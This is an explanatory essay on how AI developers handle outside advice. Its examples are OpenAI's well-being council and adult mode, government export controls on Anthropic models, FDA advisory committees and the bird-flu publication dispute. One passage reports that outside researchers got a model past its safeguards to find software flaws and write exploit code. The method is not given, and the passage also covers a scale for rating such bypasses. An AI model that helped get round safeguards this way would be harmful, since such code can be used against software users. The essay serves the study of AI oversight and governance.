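There are good reasons to separate assessments from launches. A company often uses a model internally before selling it, and an assessor working between launches faces less deadline pressure. OpenAI's first embedded assessments deliberately focus on training and internal use.

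The drawback is that nobody has to wait for the results. If Apollo finds a serious weakness in its third month, OpenAI may already have released the model Apollo was studying, and the finding will help only with the next one. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with another assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, for which Transluce would learn how test results influence release decisions. A developer that wanted such work to affect a particular launch could commit to giving assessors a minimum number of days with the final version, and to postponing the launch if it delivered that version late.

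## What happens when the developer disagrees with its advisers

In January 2026, every member of OpenAI's outside council on mental health reportedly opposed a feature the company was planning for ChatGPT. OpenAI had already told the council that it meant to go ahead. It shelved the feature two months later, but the order of events makes it doubtful that the advisers persuaded it to.

### The council and "adult mode"

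OpenAI introduced the council on 14 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the members were to advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. The company added that it remained "responsible for the decisions we make". Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists eight members, from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. By June 2026 OpenAI's page named six, omitting Sara Johansen of Stanford University and Andrew Przybylski of the University of Oxford. OpenAI did not explain the change on that page, and the change is not evidence that either of them left in protest.

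Hours after the council's launch, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. The feature, later known as adult mode, would permit explicit text conversations but no erotic images, voice or video. Altman's staff had no warning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The council had met in person the week before to review OpenAI's current work on well-being, but none of the accounts mentions whether anyone raised the subject.

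Altman defended the plan by appealing to adults' freedom. Fortune (2025) quotes him as writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and comparing the feature to age-restricted films. He could also point to the support for erotica in OpenAI's public survey. But the survey's participants had judged single responses, while the council considered what many such conversations might do to a person.

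In January, the council objected that erotic conversations could make people unhealthily emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that minors would find ways to access them. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder's introduction mentions a unanimous vote, but its account of the meeting describes only unanimous opposition, so there may have been no formal vote.

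OpenAI already had evidence for the second objection. Its age-prediction system, which it began rolling out to all consumer plans that month, at times misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. With about 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that would be roughly 12 million minors. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, gives an error rate of about 10 per cent, apparently for users of all ages, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports OpenAI's reply that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

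A developer can let fewer minors through by treating every user whose age is in doubt as a minor, but this locks out more adults. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* notes that some adults were already complaining that ChatGPT had classed them as teenagers. Even a perfect age check would not address the council's first objection, because adults can become dependent too.

### What stopped the feature

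OpenAI delayed adult mode three times. The table lists the reason reported for each delay alongside what the council and the press had done by then.

| Delay | Reported reason | Had the council objected unanimously? | Had the press reported it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From December 2025 to early 2026 | Altman declared a "code red" and told teams to concentrate on the core of ChatGPT | No | No |
| Early March 2026, with no new date | Other work mattered to more users, and "getting the experience right" would take longer | Yes | No |
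| Late March 2026, indefinitely | OpenAI wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment first | Yes | Yes |

Shrivastava's *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again* describes the first delay, which came before the January meeting. The second came before the Wall Street Journal's report, so public embarrassment over the council's objection can't explain it. OpenAI acknowledged that technical challenges and internal concerns contributed to the March postponement, but those concerns could have come from the council, the staff or both.

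OpenAI had technical problems beyond the age check. It had built its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found this hard to reverse reliably. When they trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out. OpenAI could not have launched such a product safely in early March, even if its council had supported the idea.

Some employees also asked how adult mode fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that Ryan Beiermeister, then vice president of product policy, spoke out against the feature and later lost her job. OpenAI denies that the two were connected and cites an unrelated allegation, which she rejects.

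According to The Next Web, the investors may have been decisive. Some of them asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with little upside. The company was facing at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths and had just told investors that these were among the main risks to its business. It was also cutting back generally, and in the same week it closed its video app Sora, though no council of psychologists had objected to that app.

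The best evidence for the council's influence is the reason OpenAI gave in late March. The company had earlier talked only about priorities. Now it also wanted to study emotional attachment before making any product decision, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), and the council's first objection had been about dependence. But the lawsuits raised the same worry, and a company abandoning a product for commercial reasons may prefer to announce that it is doing research. The council probably contributed to the decision, though the failing filters, the age check and the investors would very likely have led to the same result even if it had said nothing.

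OpenAI has not set a new date for the feature. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the project was still under consideration and that the old restrictions on erotic content remained in force. Meanwhile, OpenAI has launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that relies on the same kind of age prediction. 24 Канал's *ChatGPT для подростков уже запущен, но у экспертов есть серьезные сомнения* reports complaints from child-safety experts that the company had published no error rates for it. Without those rates, outsiders cannot tell whether the problem the council pointed out in January has shrunk.

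### The same advisers on parental controls

Some of the same experts had more success a few months earlier. Before OpenAI formally set up the council, it consulted several future members individually about parental controls for ChatGPT. They helped it decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. OpenAI credits them with the tone of those messages, which it wanted to sound caring to both the teenager and the family.

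This is the company's own account, and it includes no earlier draft of the messages. It is still plausible, because OpenAI had good reason to take the advice. It had already decided to offer parental controls, and it gave up nothing by making the messages gentler. Adult mode, by contrast, was a plan that the chief executive had announced publicly and expected to increase growth and revenue. OpenAI's partial uptake of AGMAI's recommendations followed the same pattern, as the company was most willing to comply where it had to give up little.

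The timing also differed. OpenAI consulted the experts on parental controls while it was still choosing what to build. It briefed the council on adult mode three months after Altman had publicly promised it, so changing course would have meant breaking that promise.

### How far people move towards advice

Nobody can observe what would have happened in the spring of 2026 without the council. Psychologists get around this problem by asking the same person for an estimate before and after receiving advice. The participant, called the judge, estimates a quantity, such as the year of a historical event, then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final answer. Since only the advice has changed in between, the experimenter can attribute the revision to it.

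The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, 1 that the judge adopted it, and 0.5 that the judge averaged it with their own initial estimate. If an executive first estimates that 4 per cent of minors will pass an age check as adults, an adviser says 14 per cent, and the executive settles on 7, the weight is (7 − 4)/(14 − 4) = 0.3.

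In *Taking Advice* (1997), Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer found that people moved about 20 to 30 per cent of the way towards an adviser's estimate. Even people with more training than their adviser moved a little, which suggests that people dislike rejecting help outright. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Weight of Advice in Decision-Making* (2023), Phoebe Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 sets of data from more than 17,000 participants and found an average of about 39 per cent. However, an average of 30 per cent may describe few actual decisions. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick showed in *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (2009) that many people do not move at all on a given question while others go halfway.

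Giving one's own view extra weight is often a mistake, though it adds little error when both parties are equally good. If their errors are independent and have the same variance, a judge who gives the advice a weight of w is left with (1 − w)² + w² of the original error variance. The best weight is 0.5, which halves the variance, but a weight of 0.39 still removes 48 per cent of it. The loss grows when the adviser knows more. If the adviser's typical error is half the judge's, the best weight is 0.8, which removes 80 per cent of the variance, while a weight of 0.39 removes only 59 per cent.

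Several things change the weight that people give:

- **Reasons.** In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger proposed that people favour their own opinions because they know the reasons for them and cannot see the adviser's. They also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.
- **Difficulty.** Francesca Gino and Don Moore (2007) had people guess strangers' weights from photographs. Participants relied on advice more when the pictures were blurred.
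- **Price.** Gino (2008) found that people gave more weight to advice they had paid for than to free advice of the same quality.
- **Power.** Leigh Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) found that people who felt powerful discounted advice more, even from experts.
- **Distance.** Thomas Schultze and colleagues (2015) found that people gave most weight to advice moderately far from their first estimate. Advice close to it often left the estimate alone and made the judge more confident.

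Several of these factors work against an unpaid council that tells a powerful executive to abandon a plan. But the experiments can't show how much weight the executive would give its advice, because their participants mostly answered questions with small stakes and had no product to sell.

A release decision also differs from an estimate in having a threshold. Suppose the executive in the example will launch the feature if fewer than 10 per cent of minors can get through. Raising the estimate from 4 to 7 per cent is a real concession to the adviser, but the launch still goes ahead. The advice would need a weight of at least 0.6 to stop it. So a developer may be telling the truth when it says it listened carefully to advisers whose advice did not change its decision. Advisers who want to change the decision should find out what the threshold is. If it were 5 per cent, the ordinary weight of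 0.3 would be enough to stop the launch.

### What overruled advisers can do

Advisers who have lost the argument inside a company can take it elsewhere. They can publish their advice, resign, or go to a regulator.

Publishing advice puts pressure on the developer only if readers care about the subject, and the adviser must be free to publish. AGMAI's members kept that freedom. OpenAI's announcement of the well-being council mentions regular check-ins and recurring meetings, but no published recommendations. The public learned of the council's objection from a newspaper two months later, partly through one member's striking phrase. A short statement in January would have explained the council's reasoning in its own words. It might also have made OpenAI more careful about what it told the council next time.

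A company may get little advice when the dispute is about the advisers themselves. In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member external council to advise it on subjects such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. One member soon withdrew, and more than 2,000 employees signed a petition against another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it had advised on anything. The employees had no authority over the council's membership, but they had leverage because Google needed their work.

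Advisers resigned over a more specific proposal at Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras. In 2019 its ethics board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, publicly proposed such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned. Axon announced a pause to the project on 5 June, three days after the proposal and a day before the nine published their statement, though Smith already knew that some were leaving.

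The resignations probably mattered, but the proposal had also met wide public criticism, so their effect is hard to isolate, as in OpenAI's case. Axon's case does show that a vote inside the company had less effect than resigning publicly. But after the resignations, nine of the people most willing to oppose Axon could no longer do so from inside.

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a study of how people respond to organisations in decline, helps explain the trade-off. Members can leave or complain, and a complaint carries more weight when the organisation believes that they might leave. Once they have left, they can no longer use that threat, although an adviser whom the company always ignores loses no influence by leaving. In an invented example, an adviser who stays has a 20 per cent chance of changing each of the next five decisions, and so can expect to change one.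 If resigning has a 30 per cent chance of stopping the present release, it is the better choice only when that release matters more than about 3.3 times as much as one of those decisions.

A council can improve its position by saying in advance what would make its members resign. The developer then knows, before it commits itself in public, whether overruling the council would lead to resignations. If members threaten to resign over every disagreement, the company will soon replace them with people who make the threat less often.

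Regulators have powers that advisers lack, but they may have no jurisdiction over a particular dispute. The US Federal Trade Commission was already investigating how chatbots affect children and teenagers when OpenAI shelved adult mode, so a council member worried about minors could have sent it evidence. California's act sets up a channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, but its special whistleblower protections cover only certain employees, not unpaid outside advisers. An adviser who has signed a confidentiality agreement would need to consult a lawyer before using either route.

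### Requests backed by state power

A government can quickly override a developer's release decision. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 with restricted access. Three days later, the US government placed export controls on both models that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

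The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, outsiders with no authority, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reports that every weaker model it tested could produce the same demonstration, and it concluded that the technique exposed nothing unique to Fable 5. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) quotes an earlier post in which the company warned that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to every developer.

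Anthropic changed the model anyway. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also stopped more harmless programming requests than the old one. The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Users got Fable 5 back the next day, after nearly three weeks without it.

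The government was far more successful than OpenAI's council at getting its advice followed. But Anthropic's compliance doesn't show that the government was right about the danger, because the company had to satisfy the government whether or not it agreed. If Anthropic's tests were sound, ordinary programmers bore the burden of a safeguard against something that other models could already do. But those tests are Anthropic's own, and it had the most to gain from that conclusion. American government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong.

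OpenAI gave way to the government without an order. On 26 June it said it would first offer its new model GPT-5.6 as a preview to selected, government-approved partners, and open it more widely in the following weeks. Wingrove and Metz report that it did this after a request from the administration. Formally this was advice, since OpenAI could have refused. But the same government had just forced a competitor to shut off two models, and a refusal might have brought a similar order, which was a far stronger threat than any the well-being council could have made.

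An outside body's power over a developer can also lead the developer to share more before the next disagreement. In its June post, Anthropic promised designated American government partners earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no legal power to require access, did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, though its lack of power may not be the reason.

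Anthropic also learned from the dispute that the two sides had no agreed way to rate how serious a method of bypassing safeguards was. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a method by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. Advisers without power could use such a scale too. With one in place, the Amazon researchers' finding would have had a score before anyone argued about what to do. But the companies would be writing the scale for their own products, and a regulator or outside tester might weigh the four criteria differently.

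### Duties to answer

A developer could also keep the decision but be required to explain publicly why it rejected the advice. Existing rules come close to requiring this.

At the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to define them "with input from trusted actors". *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes this phrase in arguing that independent bodies should help to set the limits as well as test models against them. The developers also promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as academics and the public take part in assessing a model's risks. The words "if at all" allow a company to comply by explaining that outsiders take no part.

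The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. Companies that sign it must describe how they decided to proceed with a model, including whether outside input informed the decision. If independent evaluators tested the model, the company must also say how their input informed the decision.

| Rule | What the company must explain | Who receives the explanation |
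|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (voluntary) | How outsiders take part in assessing risks, if they do | Outsiders, including governments |
| European code, safety framework | Whether outside input influences decisions to proceed, and by what process | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| European code, report on each model | Whether outside input informed the decision, and how independent evaluators' input did | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
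| California's act | How far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risk | The public |

None of these rules obliges a company to list the recommendations it received and answer each one. A developer could truthfully write that it had consulted eight experts on well-being and considered their views, and leave out that all eight were opposed. Only the European rule on independent evaluators requires something like an answer, and the advisers may never see it. The rules concern severe or systemic risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Emotional dependence on a chatbot would probably not be covered unless a company chose to treat it as a severe or systemic risk.

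METR published its exchange with OpenAI over gpt-oss, and the exchange shows that a developer can reply properly to outside advice. Readers can judge OpenAI's reasons for rejecting some recommendations, but they can't tell whether it accepted more of them because it knew it would have to reply.

Corporate governance offers some evidence from outside AI. Listed companies in the United Kingdom must follow a governance code or explain why they depart from it. *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud, 2010) examined 245 of them from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard explanations that told investors little. A duty to explain may therefore push companies towards the recommended practice, but those determined to resist may still give uninformative explanations.

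The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not require them. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must by law reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The board has long reported that recipients act on more than 80 per cent of its recommendations. This is encouraging for advisers without authority, but the duty to reply cannot fully explain the rate. The board also publishes detailed investigations of crashes that have already killed people, and many of its recommendations go to recipients the 90-day rule does not cover.

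Lerner and Tetlock's findings suggest that a duty to reply helps most when the developer knows about it before deciding. OpenAI had publicly committed to adult mode before the council considered it, so a duty to reply in January might only have led the company to defend its plan better.

If OpenAI had owed the council a reply before announcing the feature, it could have answered the two objections separately. It could have promised not to launch until the share of minors who passed as adults fell below a set level, for example 1 per cent, and published the test results. The council could have replied that 1 per cent still meant a million teenagers a week. To answer the objection about dependence, the company could have said what it would measure, for how long and in how many users, before deciding. It announced this research in late March, after five months of work on the product.

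## What advisory committees in medicine and biosecurity show

Nobody outside OpenAI can count how often the company follows its advisers. Better records exist for two groups of US government advisers, neither of which has the authority to make decisions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies can sell a medicine, consults committees of outside experts who vote in public. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the government on biological research that others could misuse. In 2012 it reversed its advice on two scientific papers about bird flu.

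### How an FDA committee works

A company that wants to sell a new drug sends the FDA the data from its trials, and the agency's staff review them. The FDA can then ask a committee for advice, but usually doesn't. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports that it does so mainly for important new types of medicine and for especially difficult decisions, and often to help settle disagreements among its own staff. A consultation goes through these steps:

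1. The FDA picks the members and screens them for conflicts of interest. Most are doctors or scientists, and some represent patients or consumers.
2. The FDA publishes briefing papers, in which its staff often reveal their own opinion. Days before a meeting in July 2026 on a melanoma drug made by Replimune, staff wrote that the trial data were "not interpretable", according to BioSpace's *Third time’s the charm for Replimune as melanoma drug earns FDA greenlight*.
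3. The company and the FDA's staff present their evidence in public. Anyone can ask to speak. HealthDay's *Most speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings support drug approval* reports that 48 per cent of public speakers between 2015 and 2023 were patients or family members.
4. The members discuss the FDA's written questions and vote on at least one, typically whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. They vote simultaneously, so that nobody can follow a colleague's lead, and then explain their votes.
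5. The FDA decides, and can go against the vote.

The explanations matter because a vote can hide serious doubts. A radiologist who voted for Replimune's drug called its data "messy". *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* searched the transcripts of the FDA's cancer committee for such doubts because its researchers suspected that a yes-or-no vote fails to capture members' uncertainty.

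### How often the FDA follows the vote

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) examined 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which committees voted on drugs or medical devices. The FDA departed from the advice in 22 per cent of cases. In those cases, it was stricter than its committee 62 times and less strict 21 times, according to *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019).

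This makes the agency look much more cautious than its advisers, but the committees also gave many more favourable recommendations than unfavourable ones. According to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019), the FDA was stricter than its committees after 23 per cent of favourable recommendations and less strict after 19 per cent of unfavourable ones, so it followed both kinds of advice about equally often. In 12 of the 21 less strict decisions, the committee had recommended a safety measure for a product already on sale, such as a new warning, and the FDA had not adopted it within a year.

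Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA acted in line with 262 (88 per cent) of the 298 votes they could compare with a later decision. For new drugs, the rate of agreement depends on when one checks the FDA's decision.

| Votes on new drugs | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
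|---|---|---|
| FDA approved the drug after a positive vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| FDA did not approve it after a negative vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| All votes in line with the FDA's action | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |

The later figures leave out eight votes that a committee replaced with a new one. They also cover a long enough period for companies to collect more data and apply again. The FDA typically took 74 days to approve a drug after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. Some drugs approved after a negative vote may therefore have met the committee's objection by then, but the members seldom had a chance to say so, because the FDA brought only eight drugs back for another vote. Six of these had lost the first vote, and all six won the second and gained approval.

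Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to depart from a committee's advice when the committee was divided. Media coverage and members' conflicts of interest made no significant difference to how often the FDA and its committees disagreed. A close vote shows that informed people can reasonably reach either conclusion, so the agency has less to explain if it sides with the minority.

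### Why agreement does not prove influence

Some agreement would occur by chance. In the later figures for new drugs, committees voted yes 71 per cent of the time and the FDA approved 78 per cent of the drugs. If the committees' votes and the FDA's decisions were unrelated, they would still have agreed in about 62 per cent of cases.

The rest could come from the evidence, because the committee and the FDA read the same trials. If each independently reached the better-supported answer 94 per cent of the time, they would agree in about 89 per cent of cases. When they agree, the FDA may also have persuaded the committee, because members read the FDA staff's assessment before they vote.

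The FDA also chooses which drugs to refer to committees. Daval and colleagues cite research showing that committees had reviewed more than half of the new drugs approved in 2010, but only 6 per cent of those approved in 2021. The 88 per cent rate of agreement is impressive if the agency mostly refers hard cases, but much less so if it mostly refers cases in which it expects support. Daval and colleagues consider that advisers may persuade the FDA, or may predict what it was going to do anyway. They add that the agency may arrange a committee to favour the decision it wants.

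Replimune's drug provides better evidence of influence, because the staff had recorded their opinion. The FDA rejected the drug in July 2025 and April 2026. On 30 July 2026 a committee voted 10 to 3 in its favour, and the agency approved it a week later. According to BioSpace's *Replimune’s melanoma drug would have been rejected again*, an internal memo shows that the reviewers had agreed on a third rejection, but a senior official overruled them and cited the committee's advice.

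This resembles the experiments where people give an estimate before and after receiving advice, except that the memo records the reviewers' first opinion, not the official's. The official may already have wanted to approve the drug. Gardner (2026), in *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*, also gives physicians and patients some credit for the agency's reversal. The committee probably made the approval easier to justify, whether or not it changed the official's opinion.

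The day before the Replimune vote, the same committee voted 9 to 3 against Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The FDA rejected the therapy in November. A study like Daval's would count this as agreement between the committee and the agency. BioSpace's *Capricor’s regulatory odyssey for DMD cell therapy hits second FDA rejection* reports that the FDA did give weak evidence of effectiveness as one reason. But the FDA had also concluded from an inspection that the trial data were unreliable, which Capricor disputes, according to BioSpace's *Capricor CEO says FDA never gave DMD cell therapy a ‘fair shake’*. That conclusion alone could have led the FDA to reject the therapy, whatever the committee had said.

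### Aducanumab

The best-known case of the FDA overruling a committee involves aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. The drug removes protein deposits in the brain called amyloid plaques. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 after an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. With more data, the company found that patients on a high dose in one trial had declined slightly more slowly than those on a placebo, but the other trial showed no benefit.

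On 6 November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether it was reasonable to treat the more favourable trial as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven members said no and the other was uncertain. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee* describes this as ten votes against approval. That fairly reflects the members' views, but they did not vote on approval itself, and the difference turned out to be important.

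The FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021 on other grounds, through a procedure called accelerated approval. It judged that removing plaques was reasonably likely to help patients. The agency had not asked the committee about this, and an FDA official had told the members that the agency was not using plaque removal as a substitute for evidence that patients benefited. Three committee members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, said it might be the worst approval decision he could remember. He later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, though its counts come from public records.

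Other institutions then limited the use of aducanumab, which the committee had no authority to do. In April 2022 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, restricted payment for the drug to patients in clinical trials. Few people ever took it. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit, citing commercial reasons. Medicare carried out its own review, so the committee's vote did not by itself cause the restriction. But because the committee met in public, doctors and insurers had a record of independent experts explaining what was wrong with the evidence.

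### What happened to the committees in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary limited the appointment of employees of companies the agency regulates to its advisory committees, which the FDA presented as a way to restore public trust. He also began to convene "expert panels" outside the committee system. The Associated Press's *FDA's New Expert Panels Are Rife With Financial Conflicts and Fringe Views* (2025) found that many speakers held contrarian opinions and had financial interests in the subjects they discussed.

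The FDA's recent expert panels resemble advisory committees, but their members give individual presentations, do not vote or answer set questions, and are not screened beforehand for conflicts of interest. According to Craven (2026), in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*, Daval and Kesselheim argue that the FDA was seeking advice after deciding what to do. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires government advisory groups to meet in public and publish their documents. A federal appeals court ruled in 1993 that the act covers people who advise as a group, not as a collection of individuals. Daval and Kesselheim think the agency designed the panels to take advantage of that distinction.

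In September 2025 the head of the FDA's drug centre, George Tidmarsh, said that the agency wanted to stop asking committees to vote on individual drugs. By then the FDA had held seven committee meetings since President Trump's return to office, compared with 22 in the same period a year earlier. Tidmarsh considered the meetings redundant now that the FDA was publishing its rejection letters, but a rejection letter comes after the decision, when outsiders can no longer influence it.

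The committees resumed in May 2026 after a nine-month gap, as Makary and other officials were leaving. BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms* reports that the committee for cell and gene therapies had only four standing members shortly before its July meetings, so the agency had to find temporary members. In September the FDA (2026) began a national search for new members.

Who sits on an advisory committee can matter more than whether it meets. In July 2026 an FDA panel narrowly recommended broader use of four unapproved peptides popular with supporters of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., although there was little evidence that the drugs were safe or effective (Fidler 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone 2026) had reported in advance that the members would include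 promoters of such products. Excluding company employees does not remove commercial ties. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees Frequently Tied to Pharma-Funded* (Millman 2026) describes research that found frequent links between these representatives and groups that drug companies fund.

### The bird-flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The NSABB case is closer to a developer's release decision, because the question was whether to publish something that nobody could take back. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, found that altered forms of the H5N1 bird-flu virus could spread between mammals through the air. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped fund both projects, and the government asked the NSABB to read the papers before publication.

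The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The government accepted this advice and announced on 20 December 2011 that it had passed the advice on to the journals. It could not compel them to comply, but they held the papers back, and *Science* wanted a way for legitimate researchers to obtain the missing details. In January leading flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year.

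Nobody found a workable way to share the details selectively. The government would have had to decide which scientists around the world needed them, and restricted sharing raised export-control problems. In February the World Health Organization convened 22 people, mostly flu specialists, who concluded that full publication after a delay would do more good than partial publication. Countries where the virus was circulating also had a claim to the results, because researchers depended on them for samples.

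At the end of March the NSABB considered revised papers. The two teams had clarified their findings and the risks, the board had received new information from the government, and a new federal policy required agencies to review certain dangerous research they funded. The members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further clarifications. The government agreed in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after Fouchier had obtained a Dutch export licence.

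Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained to the NIH that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce the result they wanted. He thought the board had heard too much from people with an interest in publication and too little from independent experts. The government's final decision matched the board's final vote, but if Osterholm was right, the government had influenced its advisers at least as much as they influenced it. His complaint does not prove that the other members were wrong to change their minds, since both the papers and the practical options had changed.

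The board's clearest effect was therefore to delay the journals' publication by several months, which the government used to write a policy. The advice did not keep the methods secret. The NSABB also could not reconsider whether anyone should have done the experiments, and AGMAI faced the same limit with OpenAI's proofs.

### How a developer differs

| | FDA committees | NSABB in 2012 | Outside advisers to AI developers |
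|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A regulator that does not sell the drug | The journals and scientists, after hearing from the government | The company that sells the model |
| Legal duties | Must publish documents and meet in public, with exceptions; for a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA must use a committee or give its reasons for not doing so | Same law on advisory groups, with closed sessions for sensitive material; no power to compel the journals | Some duties to report on outside evaluation; generally no duty to set up a council |
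| Public evidence | Briefing papers, votes and transcripts | Votes and reasons; the papers stayed confidential until publication | Whatever the developer publishes or lets advisers publish |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Screening before meetings; weaker attention to groups that drug companies fund | Federal ethics rules, though the NIH both ran the board and had funded the research | Set by each company, such as Anthropic's ban on evaluators owning its shares |
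| Commercial interest | The FDA earns nothing from sales, but industry fees pay for much of its drug review | Little money at stake, but scientists and journals stood to gain prestige | The developer loses revenue if it delays |

The rate at which the FDA follows advice, 88 per cent, is therefore a poor guide to how often a developer will. The agency loses no sales when it follows a committee that votes no. A closer comparison for a developer's council would be a group of doctors whom Biogen asked whether to apply for approval at all. Drug companies consult such groups, but they do not vote in public, so nobody can make a count like Daval's.

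The default also differs. A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, and the company has to show that it works, so a committee that votes no gets what it wanted even if the agency does nothing. In most cases a developer can release a model unless somebody stops it, so the launch goes ahead if the company doesn't act on a council's objection.

The FDA can also demand data and send inspectors, as it did with Capricor's trial. This helps its advisers, who receive an application that the agency has already examined with suspicion. An AI developer's advisers usually see only what the company agrees to show them.

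Several practices would still work in a company. A developer could write down its staff's provisional recommendation before its advisers meet, as the FDA does in its briefing papers. If the launch date or a safeguard then changed, people could see that the change came after the advice. Where publishing the recommendation would expose a weakness in the model, the developer could give the recommendation to an outside assessor and allow publication once the weakness is fixed. Advisers could also vote simultaneously and explain their votes, which would take almost no extra effort.

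The aducanumab case suggests another rule, that a developer should go back to its advisers if it changes its reason for a release after hearing their advice. For example, a council might object that a chatbot's age check is too weak, and the company might respond by limiting the chatbot to paying customers. The council would not yet have said whether payment is a good enough test of age. The NSABB did get to vote on the revised papers, which let its members accept changes that met their objections.

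The bird-flu dispute also shows why a developer should work out how to restrict access before it needs to. The NSABB's first recommendation was a compromise between secrecy and full publication, and it failed partly because nobody had a system for deciding who could see the details. Developers have such systems for models on their own servers, as OpenAI had for GPT-6 Cyber, but not for published weights. An adviser who wants a compromise on weights has to ask for it before they are published.

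Finally, public advice can reach people who have the power the advisers lack. A hospital that had read a council's objections to a medical chatbot could refuse to buy it, much as Medicare restricted payment for aducanumab. This depends on the developer letting its advisers publish. U.S. federal law requires openness when an agency consults a committee, but it does not apply to a council that a company sets up.
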